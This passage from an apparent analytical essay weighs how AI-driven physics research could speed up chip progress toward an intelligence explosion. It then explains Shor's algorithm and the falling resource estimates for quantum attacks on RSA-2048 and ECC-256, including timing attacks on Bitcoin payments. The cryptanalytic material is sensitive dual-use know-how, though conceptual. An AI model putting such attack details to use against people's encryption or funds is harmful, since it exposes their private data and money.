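Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that its operators spend a fixed amount on the chips that run it. When a dollar buys twice the computation, they can run twice as much AI research, so $R$ is proportional to $H$. The growth rate of price-performance then follows

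$$\frac{1}{H}\frac{dH}{dt} \propto H^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

It rises over time if the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than one. This ratio is the number of times price-performance eventually doubles when research effort doubles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling takes 2.5 years and that each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes about 1.9 years and the third 1.4. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 3.75 years and the third 5.6. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings would fit within ten years. In practice, the physical limits of chips would stop the doublings, so the model is more useful for judging whether a loop would begin to accelerate than for predicting where it would end.

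The historical record for hardware seems to favour the loop. Davidson and colleagues report that price-performance has doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research, well above the one doubling that the condition requires. They expect a lower figure in future because the historical one counts all research inputs, including laboratories and equipment, while an AI would directly supply only the thinking. Progress may also slow as chips approach physical limits. Even so, they think the figure will probably stay above one.

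The feedback argument is compatible with evidence, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the semiconductor industry has needed ever more researchers to keep its progress steady. Better chips didn't produce more human physicists, so as new ideas got harder to find, the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them. In the feedback argument, the researchers are AIs, so better chips automatically provide more of them.

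However, adding researchers may not increase progress proportionally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that duplicating a research team, unlike duplicating a factory, may not double its output, because both teams may make the same discovery. Progress depends on how well researchers can divide a problem and combine their results. In a shorter version, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he allows that coordination might improve quickly enough for an explosion to happen anyway. If it improves only slowly, automated research may grow faster than human research without accelerating indefinitely. Physics may be quite vulnerable to this limit, since a million simulated physicists may all have to wait for the same experiment.

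### How much of AI progress comes from hardware

The loop could satisfy this condition and still make little difference if hardware contributes little to AI progress. Researchers measure the inputs to AI in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Physical computation is what developers spend multiplied by what each dollar buys, so

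$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{price-performance} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

If an algorithm reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold even though nobody has bought a chip.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training the largest models has been growing 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives about 5.2-fold annual growth in physical computation, close to the fivefold growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports since 2020. The periods differ, so the match is only a rough check. Individual companies have raised their overall spending on computation at similar rates. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

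The price-performance figure comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It implies a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. But price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Physics accounts for only part of this growth, because price-performance also depends on chip design and the seller's profit margin. At the end of 2025, one of Google's chips delivered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI prices Google's chip at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at the sale price. Some of the gap is therefore Nvidia's margin, and Nvidia could raise the measured price-performance of its chips just by charging less.

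Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates that it grows threefold to fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of getting a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. Other estimates differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, finds somewhat faster progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gets only 1.6-fold a year when he holds training data and model size fixed, which excludes some gains that other methods count.

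In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate includes better training data and the later stages of training, which most earlier estimates largely missed. Ho doesn't put much trust in any particular number, including his own.

Effective compute is the product of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its annual growth multiple. If algorithms improve threefold a year, price-performance accounts for about a seventh of the growth, algorithms for about two-fifths and spending for a little under half. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the share from price-performance falls to a tenth. Even with Gundlach's low estimate of algorithmic progress, price-performance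 accounts for less than a fifth.

Suppose, for illustration, that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years without new physics, somewhat slower than Epoch AI measures, and every 1.25 years with it. Over five years, the new physics makes price-performance grow 16-fold instead of fourfold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they contribute a factor of $3^5 = 243$ over the same period, regardless of the physics. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year contributes a further factor of 525. Effective compute then grows about 2-million-fold with the new physics and about 510,000-fold without it. Because growth is so fast in both cases, the new physics gets developers to the original five-year total only about six months early.

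Spending can't keep growing at this rate forever, though, and hardware will matter more when that growth slows. If spending in the example stayed flat, the new physics would save about ten months. Hardware also looks more important across the whole industry than in the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year, so better hardware accounts for roughly two-fifths of that growth. Much of this computing power goes to running trained models, and any large workforce of AI researchers would depend on it.

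### Whether AI research runs short of computation

These shares support the view that a physics-only AI would add little. Developers are getting far more from software and spending than from better chips, and such a system contributes to neither directly. Those who give hardware more weight reply that the formula treats its factors as independent, even though researchers need computation to find better algorithms. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, so somebody has to pay for a large-scale test.

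Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computation in AI research. They combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ in a formula that economists often use for two inputs:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ reflects how much compute matters, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above one, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing better experiments. If it is below one, progress hits a ceiling when compute stops growing, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

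Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages, these companies used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then swapped raw compute for the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, a company gains nothing from extra researchers unless it can also run more large experiments.

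Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, because they had only one report of the ratio, for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

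If large experiments are the bottleneck, cheaper chips may not relieve it. The number of large experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute needed to train its largest model. A company that uses better chips to double both can run no more large experiments than before. To run more, it would have to keep its largest model the same size and use the extra compute for research, which competing companies have rarely wanted to do.

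Ho gives another reason to doubt that hardware and algorithms are separate. Gundlach's team compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network. To do equally well, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations of training and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extrapolating the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. On this account, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using old ideas on more hardware, and hardware deserves more credit than the shares above give it. But the small experiments stop at least five orders of magnitude short of $10^{23}$ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is close to a guess.

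Better training data may explain much of the progress instead. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the training compute. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. He leans towards expecting strong compute bottlenecks, but still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of automating AI research.

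Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining itself. They calculate that it would be if each one-point rise in a combined index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but rising. They calculated the threshold for a fixed supply of compute, so better chips would add to any progress from this feedback loop in software. They warn that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could weaken the loop.

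The dispute remains open partly because nobody has run an experiment that gives researchers less compute and measures how much they slow down. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments of this kind in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could hold back AI progress, but leaves it out of the model for later work. Meanwhile, AI is supplying more of the labour. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. If labour becomes plentiful while compute stays scarce, each extra chip should become more valuable to AI research.

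Even if compute were severely scarce, physics might not matter much, because developers can also get more compute by buying more chips. Spending now contributes about three times as much to the growth of physical computation as improvements in price-performance do. The bottleneck argument most strongly supports the case against physics-only AI if money, electricity or factory space runs short and better chips become the main way left to get more compute.

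### Whether a physics-only AI can close the loop

A physics-only AI can't complete the feedback loop by itself. Chip companies have to turn its discoveries into working chips, and an AI developer has to buy them and train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, so one weak link can weaken the whole loop. An AI that gets better only at physics doesn't strengthen most of the links.

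The same problem limits how much physics-only AI could speed up hardware. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that physics takes up a fifth of the time it takes to develop each generation of chips. An AI that did the physics instantly would shorten the cycle by a fifth. For the doubling time to halve, as the earlier example assumed, physics would have to take up at least half of the cycle, unless the discoveries also made each generation a bigger improvement than the last.

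Other AI systems may do the steps in the loop that a physics-only AI can't, as Drexler envisions. General models already write much of the software at AI companies, and better chips would let those companies run more of these models. The physics-only AI would then strengthen a loop that it couldn't sustain alone. Its contribution would depend on what the general models couldn't already do, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that they can do a good deal of physics too.

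People also have more chances to slow this loop than one made only of software. Davidson and colleagues note that progress in chip technology would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A government in any of these countries could delay a new technology, but the companies would have little reason to, since a chipmaker that rejected a better material would mostly lose sales to one that used it.

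## The view that quantum computing research endangers public-key cryptography

Physics research could do harm more directly through quantum computing than through better chips, which could do harm by speeding up AI development. Anyone who built a large enough quantum computer could immediately use it to read private messages and forge signatures. Nobody has such a machine, but researchers have found ways to break public-key cryptography with far fewer qubits than they thought necessary in 2012. Most of these methods assume no better hardware than the earlier estimates did.

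### Factoring as a search for a period

Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives methods for both problems whose number of steps grows only as a power of the number of digits. The best known methods for ordinary computers slow down much more sharply as numbers get longer. Shor's factoring method first turns the problem into finding the interval at which a sequence of numbers repeats.

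Take the number to factor, $N$, and choose a smaller number $g$ that shares no factor with it. Then list the powers of $g$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $N$. The list always comes back to 1 and starts again. The number of steps this takes is the period, $r$. For $N = 15$ and $g = 7$, the first four powers leave these remainders:

$$7^1 \to 7, \qquad 7^2 \to 4, \qquad 7^3 \to 13, \qquad 7^4 \to 1.$$

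The next power leaves 7 again, so the period is 4. Because $7^4$ leaves a remainder of 1, the number $7^4 - 1$ is a multiple of 15. It is also a difference of two squares:

$$7^4 - 1 = (7^2 - 1)(7^2 + 1) = 48 \times 50.$$

Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, but their product is, so each must share a factor greater than 1 with 15. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two factors of 15. Ordinary computers find greatest common divisors very quickly, even for enormous numbers.

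Some choices of $g$ fail, such as 14. Its powers leave remainders of 14, 1, 14, 1 and so on, so the period is 2. The same steps then give 13, which shares no factor with 15, and 15 itself. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) explain in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that a random choice works at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

The only hard part is finding the period. Listing four powers of 7 is easy, but for a 2,048-bit number the period is normally far too long to list.

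### How interference reveals the period

A quantum computer can find the period of 7 with two groups of qubits. The first group, of four qubits, holds the exponent in an equal superposition of all values from 0 to 15. The machine then pairs each exponent with its remainder, which it computes in the second group. Measuring the second group gives one remainder at random. If that remainder is 4, the first group then holds only the exponents that produce it, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.

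These exponents are one period apart, but a measurement would return just one of them. Running everything again wouldn't help much, because the second run would probably produce a different remainder and so a different set of exponents. The machine therefore applies a quantum Fourier transform to the first group before measuring it. This operation gives each possible outcome $y$ an amplitude with one contribution from each exponent:

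$$A(y) = \tfrac{1}{8}\left(e^{2\pi i \cdot 2y/16} + e^{2\pi i \cdot 6y/16} + e^{2\pi i \cdot 10y/16} + e^{2\pi i \cdot 14y/16}\right).$$

Each term is like an arrow of fixed length. For $y = 1$ the arrows point at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, so they cancel, and the machine never returns 1. For $y = 4$ they all point the same way and add up to an amplitude of size $\tfrac12$, which gives a probability of $\tfrac14$. The same happens for 0, 8 and 12, and every other outcome cancels. If the machine had found a different remainder, all four arrows would have turned by the same angle, leaving the probabilities unchanged. The transform therefore removes the random starting point but keeps the spacing.

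Dividing the outcome by 16 gives 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The fractions ¼ and ¾ have the period, 4, as their denominator. The fraction ½ suggests a period of 2, but $7^2$ leaves a remainder of 4, not 1, which rules that out. A result of 0 gives no information about the period. In this example the machine succeeds half the time, and an ordinary computer can immediately check whether it has.

With a large number, the outcomes cluster near the right fractions instead of landing exactly on them, so the exponent needs more qubits. Shor's original method uses twice as many qubits for the exponent as $N$ has bits. The Fourier transform takes almost no work, according to Gidney and Ekerå. Nearly all the work goes into computing the powers. An ordinary computer can compute the power for a single exponent thousands of bits long in under a second, but a quantum computer has to compute the powers in superposition,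 on hardware that keeps making errors.

Recent estimates for RSA use a variant by Ekerå and Johan Håstad, in which the quantum computer finds the sum of the two secret primes, $p + q$. Since their product $N$ is public, they are the two solutions of

$$x^2 - (p+q)x + N = 0.$$

For 15, the sum of the prime factors is 8, and $x^2 - 8x + 15 = 0$ has the solutions 3 and 5. The variant cuts the total exponent length from $2n$ to about $1.5n$ qubits, where $n$ is the number of bits in $N$, so it needs fewer multiplications.

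### How the method carries over to elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography the public key is a point $Q = kG$, and the attacker wants the secret number $k$. *Normalizer Circuits and Quantum Computation* (2016) describes how John Proos and Christof Zalka adapted Shor's method to this problem. The quantum computer works with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$f(a,b) = aG + bQ = (a + kb)G.$$

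This function also repeats, because the result stays the same when $a$ goes up by $k$ and $b$ goes down by 1. If $k = 3$, for example, $a = 1, b = 1$ gives $4G$, and so does $a = 4, b = 0$. The machine puts both numbers in superposition, computes the points, applies a Fourier transform to each number and measures them. An ordinary computer can then usually work out $k$ from the two results with one division, using remainders.

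When a quantum computer attacks an elliptic-curve key, much of the work is adding points instead of multiplying remainders. The attack also takes less work than one on RSA, because elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers. Quantum computers will therefore probably break ECC-256, the more modern system, before RSA-2048.

Shor's algorithm gives no comparable advantage against the ciphers that encrypt data once two computers share a key. The best general quantum attack on those ciphers is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up a trial-and-error search for the key. Żarski and colleagues estimate that using it to attack the cipher AES-128 would take about $2^{64}$ steps that must run one after another. The US standards agency NIST still approves AES-128.

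### Three layers of cost

The size of a codebreaking quantum computer depends on the algorithm, the error correction and the hardware. The algorithm determines how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the attack needs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and engineers can build any arithmetic out of such gates. The error-correcting code determines how many physical qubits each logical qubit and each gate needs. The hardware determines how often physical qubits fail, how long each round of error checks takes and which qubits can interact.

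Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), in *Surface codes*, worked through these layers for a 2,000-bit number. Their algorithm used about 4,000 logical qubits and 300 billion Toffoli gates in sequence. With physical errors at a tenth of the threshold rate, each logical qubit took about 14,500 physical qubits, or 58 million in all. The surface code can't carry out a Toffoli gate directly, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" and use up seven of them for each gate. Making the required 2.2 trillion magic states in 27 hours would take about a billion more physical qubits, over 94% of the machine. Fowler and colleagues calculated that reducing the error rate by another factor of ten would cut the total to about 130 million physical qubits.

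Quantum hardware is clearly physics, while the codebreaking algorithm is mostly number theory and circuit design. Error correction is harder to classify, because the surface code grew out of Alexei Kitaev's toric code, which he devised while looking for simple models of topological order, a subject in condensed matter physics. An operator who let a physics-only AI study topological order would struggle to justify excluding quantum error-correcting codes. Excluding both these codes and algorithms would matter a great deal, because they account for most of the reduction since 2012 in the resources needed for quantum codebreaking.

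### How the estimates fell

By 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå had reduced the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 to 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. They replaced groups of multiplications with lookups in small tables and used the Ekerå–Håstad variant. Their method takes 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 340 billion for the 2012 method at the same key length. They also used much better ways of making magic states.

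Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, then estimated that a machine with under a million qubits could factor such a number in less than a week. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher had found a way to do the arithmetic with fewer than 2,048 logical qubits, which most experts had assumed was the minimum. Their method computes a long product through its remainders on division by many small primes, one prime at a time. It keeps only a short approximation to part of the result, which is enough to find the period. But the method took about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, with about 1,400 logical qubits.

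Gidney also stored idle logical qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. The total came to 897,864 physical qubits. One run takes about 12 hours and the attack needs about nine runs, so the expected time is just under five days. He rounded up both the qubit count and the time to leave some slack.

Gidney kept the 2019 hardware assumptions: a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand gates, and a round of error checks every microsecond. The twentyfold reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from changes to the algorithm and the error correction. He wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions.

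In *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), Webster, Berent and colleagues changed one of them by allowing qubits to interact with others further away, which makes quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes possible. Each block of these codes can hold many logical qubits, whereas a surface-code patch holds one. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month. Pappalardo and colleagues give an even lower figure of 22,593 qubits for 3.14 days. Their design uses cat qubits, hardware in which one of the two basic kinds of error is very rare. Their paper is cited in a later version of *Revisiting Shor's quantum algorithm for computing general discrete logarithms* (2019).

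The estimates for elliptic curves have fallen as well. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (March 2026) gave two designs for attacking ECC-256 but withheld the circuits. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 and 70 million. Both should fit on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the roughly 9 million in an earlier estimate for light-based hardware. They allow 10 microseconds per gate for the control electronics to react and add 50% for overheads, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23.

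In the same month, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) considered a different kind of machine in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. It would hold individual atoms in beams of light and move them during the computation so that any two could interact, which suits qLDPC codes very well. One of their codes uses 5,278 physical qubits to hold 1,480 logical ones. The smallest version of the machine has 9,739 atoms, but it carries out Toffoli gates one at a time, and each takes almost a second. By Cain and colleagues' formula, 90 million gates would take about 900 days. A version with 11,961 atoms would take 264 days, and one with about 26,000 could finish in ten days if it could carry out as many as 130 gates at once.

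The table sets these estimates side by side. The last column multiplies the number of qubits by the running time in days.

| Year | Target | Source | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed hardware | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,000-bit number | Fowler and colleagues | About 1 billion | 27 hours | Flat grid, errors at a tenth of the threshold | 1.1 billion |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond rounds | 6 million |
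| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Gidney | Under 1 million | About 5 days | Same as 2019 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer links, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond rounds | 3 million |
| 2026 | ECC-256 | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Same as 2019 | Under 8,000 |
| 2026 | ECC-256 | Cain and colleagues | 9,739 | About 900 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds | 9 million |
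| 2026 | ECC-256 | Cain and colleagues | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, 1-millisecond rounds, many gates at once | 260,000 |

### Why the rows are not like for like

The last three rows concern an easier target than the rows above them, so the drop in physical qubits from a billion to ten thousand over 14 years is not a like-for-like comparison. Breaking RSA-2048 on the smaller atomic machines would take decades. Cain and colleagues' fastest design for it would take 97 days with about 102,000 atoms, again assuming that many gates can run at once.

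The reductions in qubits also come with longer running times. Between 2019 and 2025 the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of about 22, while the running time grew about sixteenfold, so qubit-days fell by only about a quarter. This still helps an attacker, since a machine that runs for five days is probably easier to build than one 20 times larger. A run of two and a half years is less practical, because the attacker would have to keep thousands of atoms under control throughout, replacing those that escape, and the owner of the key might change it in the meantime.

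The best features of several rows can't be combined, because the designs run at different speeds. Webster and colleagues get down to 100,000 qubits only with microsecond rounds. If a round takes a millisecond and 0.1% of operations fail, which they consider typical of neutral atoms, their design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Cain and colleagues assume millisecond rounds, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. At three milliseconds, their ten-day attack would take a month.

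The evidence behind the rows varies too. Babbush and colleagues assume a scaled-up version of chips that Google has already demonstrated. They object that Webster and colleagues' design requires each qubit to connect to ten others, some of them far away, and relies on codes that nobody has simulated extensively or can yet decode efficiently. They think half a million qubits on a flat grid may be easier to build than 100,000 with those connections. Cain and colleagues could not simulate the lowest error rates they need, so they extrapolated from higher ones. They call their estimates for the faster designs preliminary. Commercial interests may also affect what researchers assume. Babbush's team works largely at Google, Webster's at Iceberg Quantum and much of Cain's at Oratomic, and all three companies develop quantum computing.

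The comparison between 2019 and 2025 is the fairest, because Gidney made both estimates and assumed the same hardware. It shows that a machine can become more dangerous to cryptography without being changed. The lower estimates from 2026 depend partly on hardware that nobody has built. A physics-only AI could contribute to that hardware even if its operator banned all work on codes and algorithms.

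### The machines that exist

Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, surveyed the hardware available in June 2026. The largest machines had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, including IBM's Condor, with 1,121, and Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms. Żarski and colleagues, whose evidence runs to 30 September 2026, describe the range as hundreds to a few thousand.

Logical qubit counts are much lower. Gershteyn and Alber report 48 on Quantinuum's Helios and up to 96 on a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. The attacks on ECC-256 need about 1,200, which is about 12 times as many as the best machines have.

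That comparison is too generous, because logical qubits differ in quality. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs logical qubits that each fail no more than about once in $10^{15}$ rounds of checks. In the surface code, each one takes a patch of 1,352 physical qubits, more than the whole Condor chip has. Google's Willow has 105 physical qubits, enough for one distance-7 logical qubit, which takes 97. Experiments on Willow showed that logical errors become rarer as the patch grows, which large machines depend on.

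Neutral atoms look closest if one counts only physical qubits. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 of them in a single array, more than half the number in Cain and colleagues' smallest design, but have not computed with it. The largest system to perform the full range of error-corrected operations had about 500 atoms, and its error rate was about half the threshold. Cain and colleagues know of no obstacle to combining the two achievements, though they expect it to take a lot of engineering. The high-quality gates that the attack needs have so far worked only on regions of a few hundred atoms, partly because they require intense laser light.

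How far away the danger seems depends on which estimate of the required hardware one believes. Gershteyn and Alber say that existing machines fall short by a factor of 400 to 500 even on what they call the most aggressive estimate of 2026, half a million superconducting qubits. If 10,000 atoms are enough, the largest existing machines fall short by a factor of eight or nine, though none of them can yet run the codes that the 10,000-atom design requires.

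### The case that defenders have time

Defenders can protect themselves against quantum codebreaking before it becomes possible. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers establish a shared secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures. Widely used software such as OpenSSH, OpenSSL and Java now supports post-quantum cryptography, which already protects some internet traffic.

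The official timetable is quite relaxed. A draft NIST report proposed deprecating the vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. Google has set an earlier target of 2029 for its own systems. Gidney endorsed the NIST dates in 2025. He didn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

Gershteyn and Alber apply the same reasoning to Bitcoin and Ethereum. They calculate that a migration begun promptly in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, several years before a quantum computer could threaten either blockchain, even on an optimistic forecast of 2035. They think the main obstacle is getting a blockchain's users to agree, since the technology already exists. They also dismiss the popular fear that quantum computers will take over Bitcoin mining. Mining is a blind search, so only Grover's algorithm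 helps, and even a quantum computer far faster than any now planned would mine at about a tenth the speed of a single specialised chip.

On this view, quantum physics would be dangerous only if people ignored a warning they have had since 1994. Research showing that the attack needs fewer resources than previously thought may even make the world safer by persuading companies to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography sooner.

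### Why starting in time may not be enough

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Replacing the cryptography later protects only later messages. Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher, put the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for $x$ years, migration takes $y$ years and a codebreaking machine arrives in $z$ years, some data will be exposed whenever

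$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a hospital needs to keep its records secret for 15 years and takes five years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. Records it sends just before the migration ends must stay secret for 20 years from today. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years, an attacker who stored the traffic can read those records five years too early, even though the hospital finished migrating a decade before the machine existed.

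Key exchange, the part of public-key cryptography exposed to recording, is also the easiest to replace. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can migrate it now at little cost, but that signatures and slow radio links are much harder to migrate. Signatures are not at risk from recording in the same way, because forging one achieves nothing once everybody has stopped accepting the old system. They are at risk if anybody still accepts that system when quantum computers become able to break it.

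Many devices are difficult to switch to new cryptography. Babbush and colleagues list electronic passports, sensors with little computing power, and the checks computers run on their own software when they start up or install an update. If a manufacturer has built the old signature check permanently into a chip, a software update can't remove it. Gidney returned to this problem in 2026 and singled out hardware companies as the ones that might not switch in time.

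Choosing a replacement also carries some risk. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after other researchers published an attack. An attack that runs on ordinary computers broke SIKE, another candidate, in 2022. Neither scheme had become a standard, so the evaluation worked as intended. But Żarski and colleagues cite the HAWK episode as a reason to build systems whose cryptography can be changed again.

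### Blockchains as the hardest case

Cryptocurrencies combine most of these difficulties. They rely on elliptic curves with short keys, and a forged signature can move money that no bank will return. Changing the system requires broad agreement among people with no common authority. Post-quantum signatures take up more space, and earlier proposals to increase the amount of data Bitcoin's network carries caused bitter disputes and splits. Gershteyn and Alber surveyed the 20 largest cryptocurrencies and found that none had fully switched to post-quantum cryptography.

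A quantum attacker needs to see the public key. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a scrambled version of it, and the key becomes visible when the owner spends from the address. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that about 6 million bitcoins, or 30% of the supply, have visible keys. The owners of about 3.7 million can move them to safer addresses if they act in time. The other 2.3 million are probably lost or abandoned, so nobody can move them until somebody breaks their keys. Babbush and colleagues discuss whether governments should treat recovering them like salvaging a shipwreck.

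The speed of the first machine would determine which other coins were in danger. The part of the attack that uses only the known point $G$ is the same for every key, so a machine could do it in advance. Once a public key appeared, a superconducting machine would need another 9 to 12 minutes to find the private key. Bitcoin adds a new block of payments every ten minutes on average, but at irregular intervals. The chance that none arrives within nine minutes is $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41%. In that time a thief could work out the private key and send the same coins elsewhere with a higher fee. Gershteyn and Alber put the realistic chance of success nearer 30%, since messages take time to spread. Ethereum settles a payment in about 12 seconds, too fast for this attack, but many of its accounts have public keys that are permanently visible.

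A neutral-atom machine that took ten days to break a key could steal only coins whose keys had been visible for a long time. Bitcoin's users could then protect many of their coins by never using an address twice while they argued about a permanent solution. With a fast machine, they would not have this interval. Babbush and colleagues expect such a machine to be able to attack payments in progress at about the same time as old, exposed coins.

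Some newer systems would remain vulnerable even if an attacker had a quantum computer only briefly, because they depend on secret numbers that their founders generated once and then destroyed. A single quantum computation could recover such a number from public data, and the attacker could then use it repeatedly on an ordinary computer. Babbush and colleagues mention Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is paying whom, as one example. Bitcoin does not have this weakness.

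### Odds and dates

In June, Gidney (2026) wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that a codebreaking quantum computer might exist "within years". He put the chance above 10% but not above 50%, and argued that for anyone responsible for security, a chance above 10% is high enough to act on. He did not say how many years, so his odds are hard to compare with other forecasts.

In *Brace for impact* (2025), Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo proposed a series of progressively harder elliptic-curve puzzles and estimated that such a machine would arrive between 2027 and 2033. The early end of that range now looks very unlikely. Somebody would have to go from about 100 logical qubits to more than 1,000, and make them far more reliable, in little more than a year.

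Gershteyn and Alber give the most explicit forecast, with a chance of about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. They averaged surveys of experts, which centre on 2038 to 2040, with their own model of hardware progress, which centres on about 2052. The chance by 2035 ranges from about 8% to 24%, depending on how much weight the surveys get. Neither author works in quantum computing (one is affiliated with biomedical organisations and the other with an AI company), but they state their assumptions clearly enough for others to change them.

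Two of those assumptions may make the forecast too late. The forecast's range of requirements starts at half a million physical qubits, which excludes the neutral-atom designs that need fewer. It also assumes that the requirement will halve every 4 to 20 years, whereas the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved about every 16 months between 2019 and 2025. That pace can't continue indefinitely, and Gidney saw no way to cut the number another tenfold on the same hardware. But researchers have spent less effort on elliptic curves and may have more reductions left to find there.

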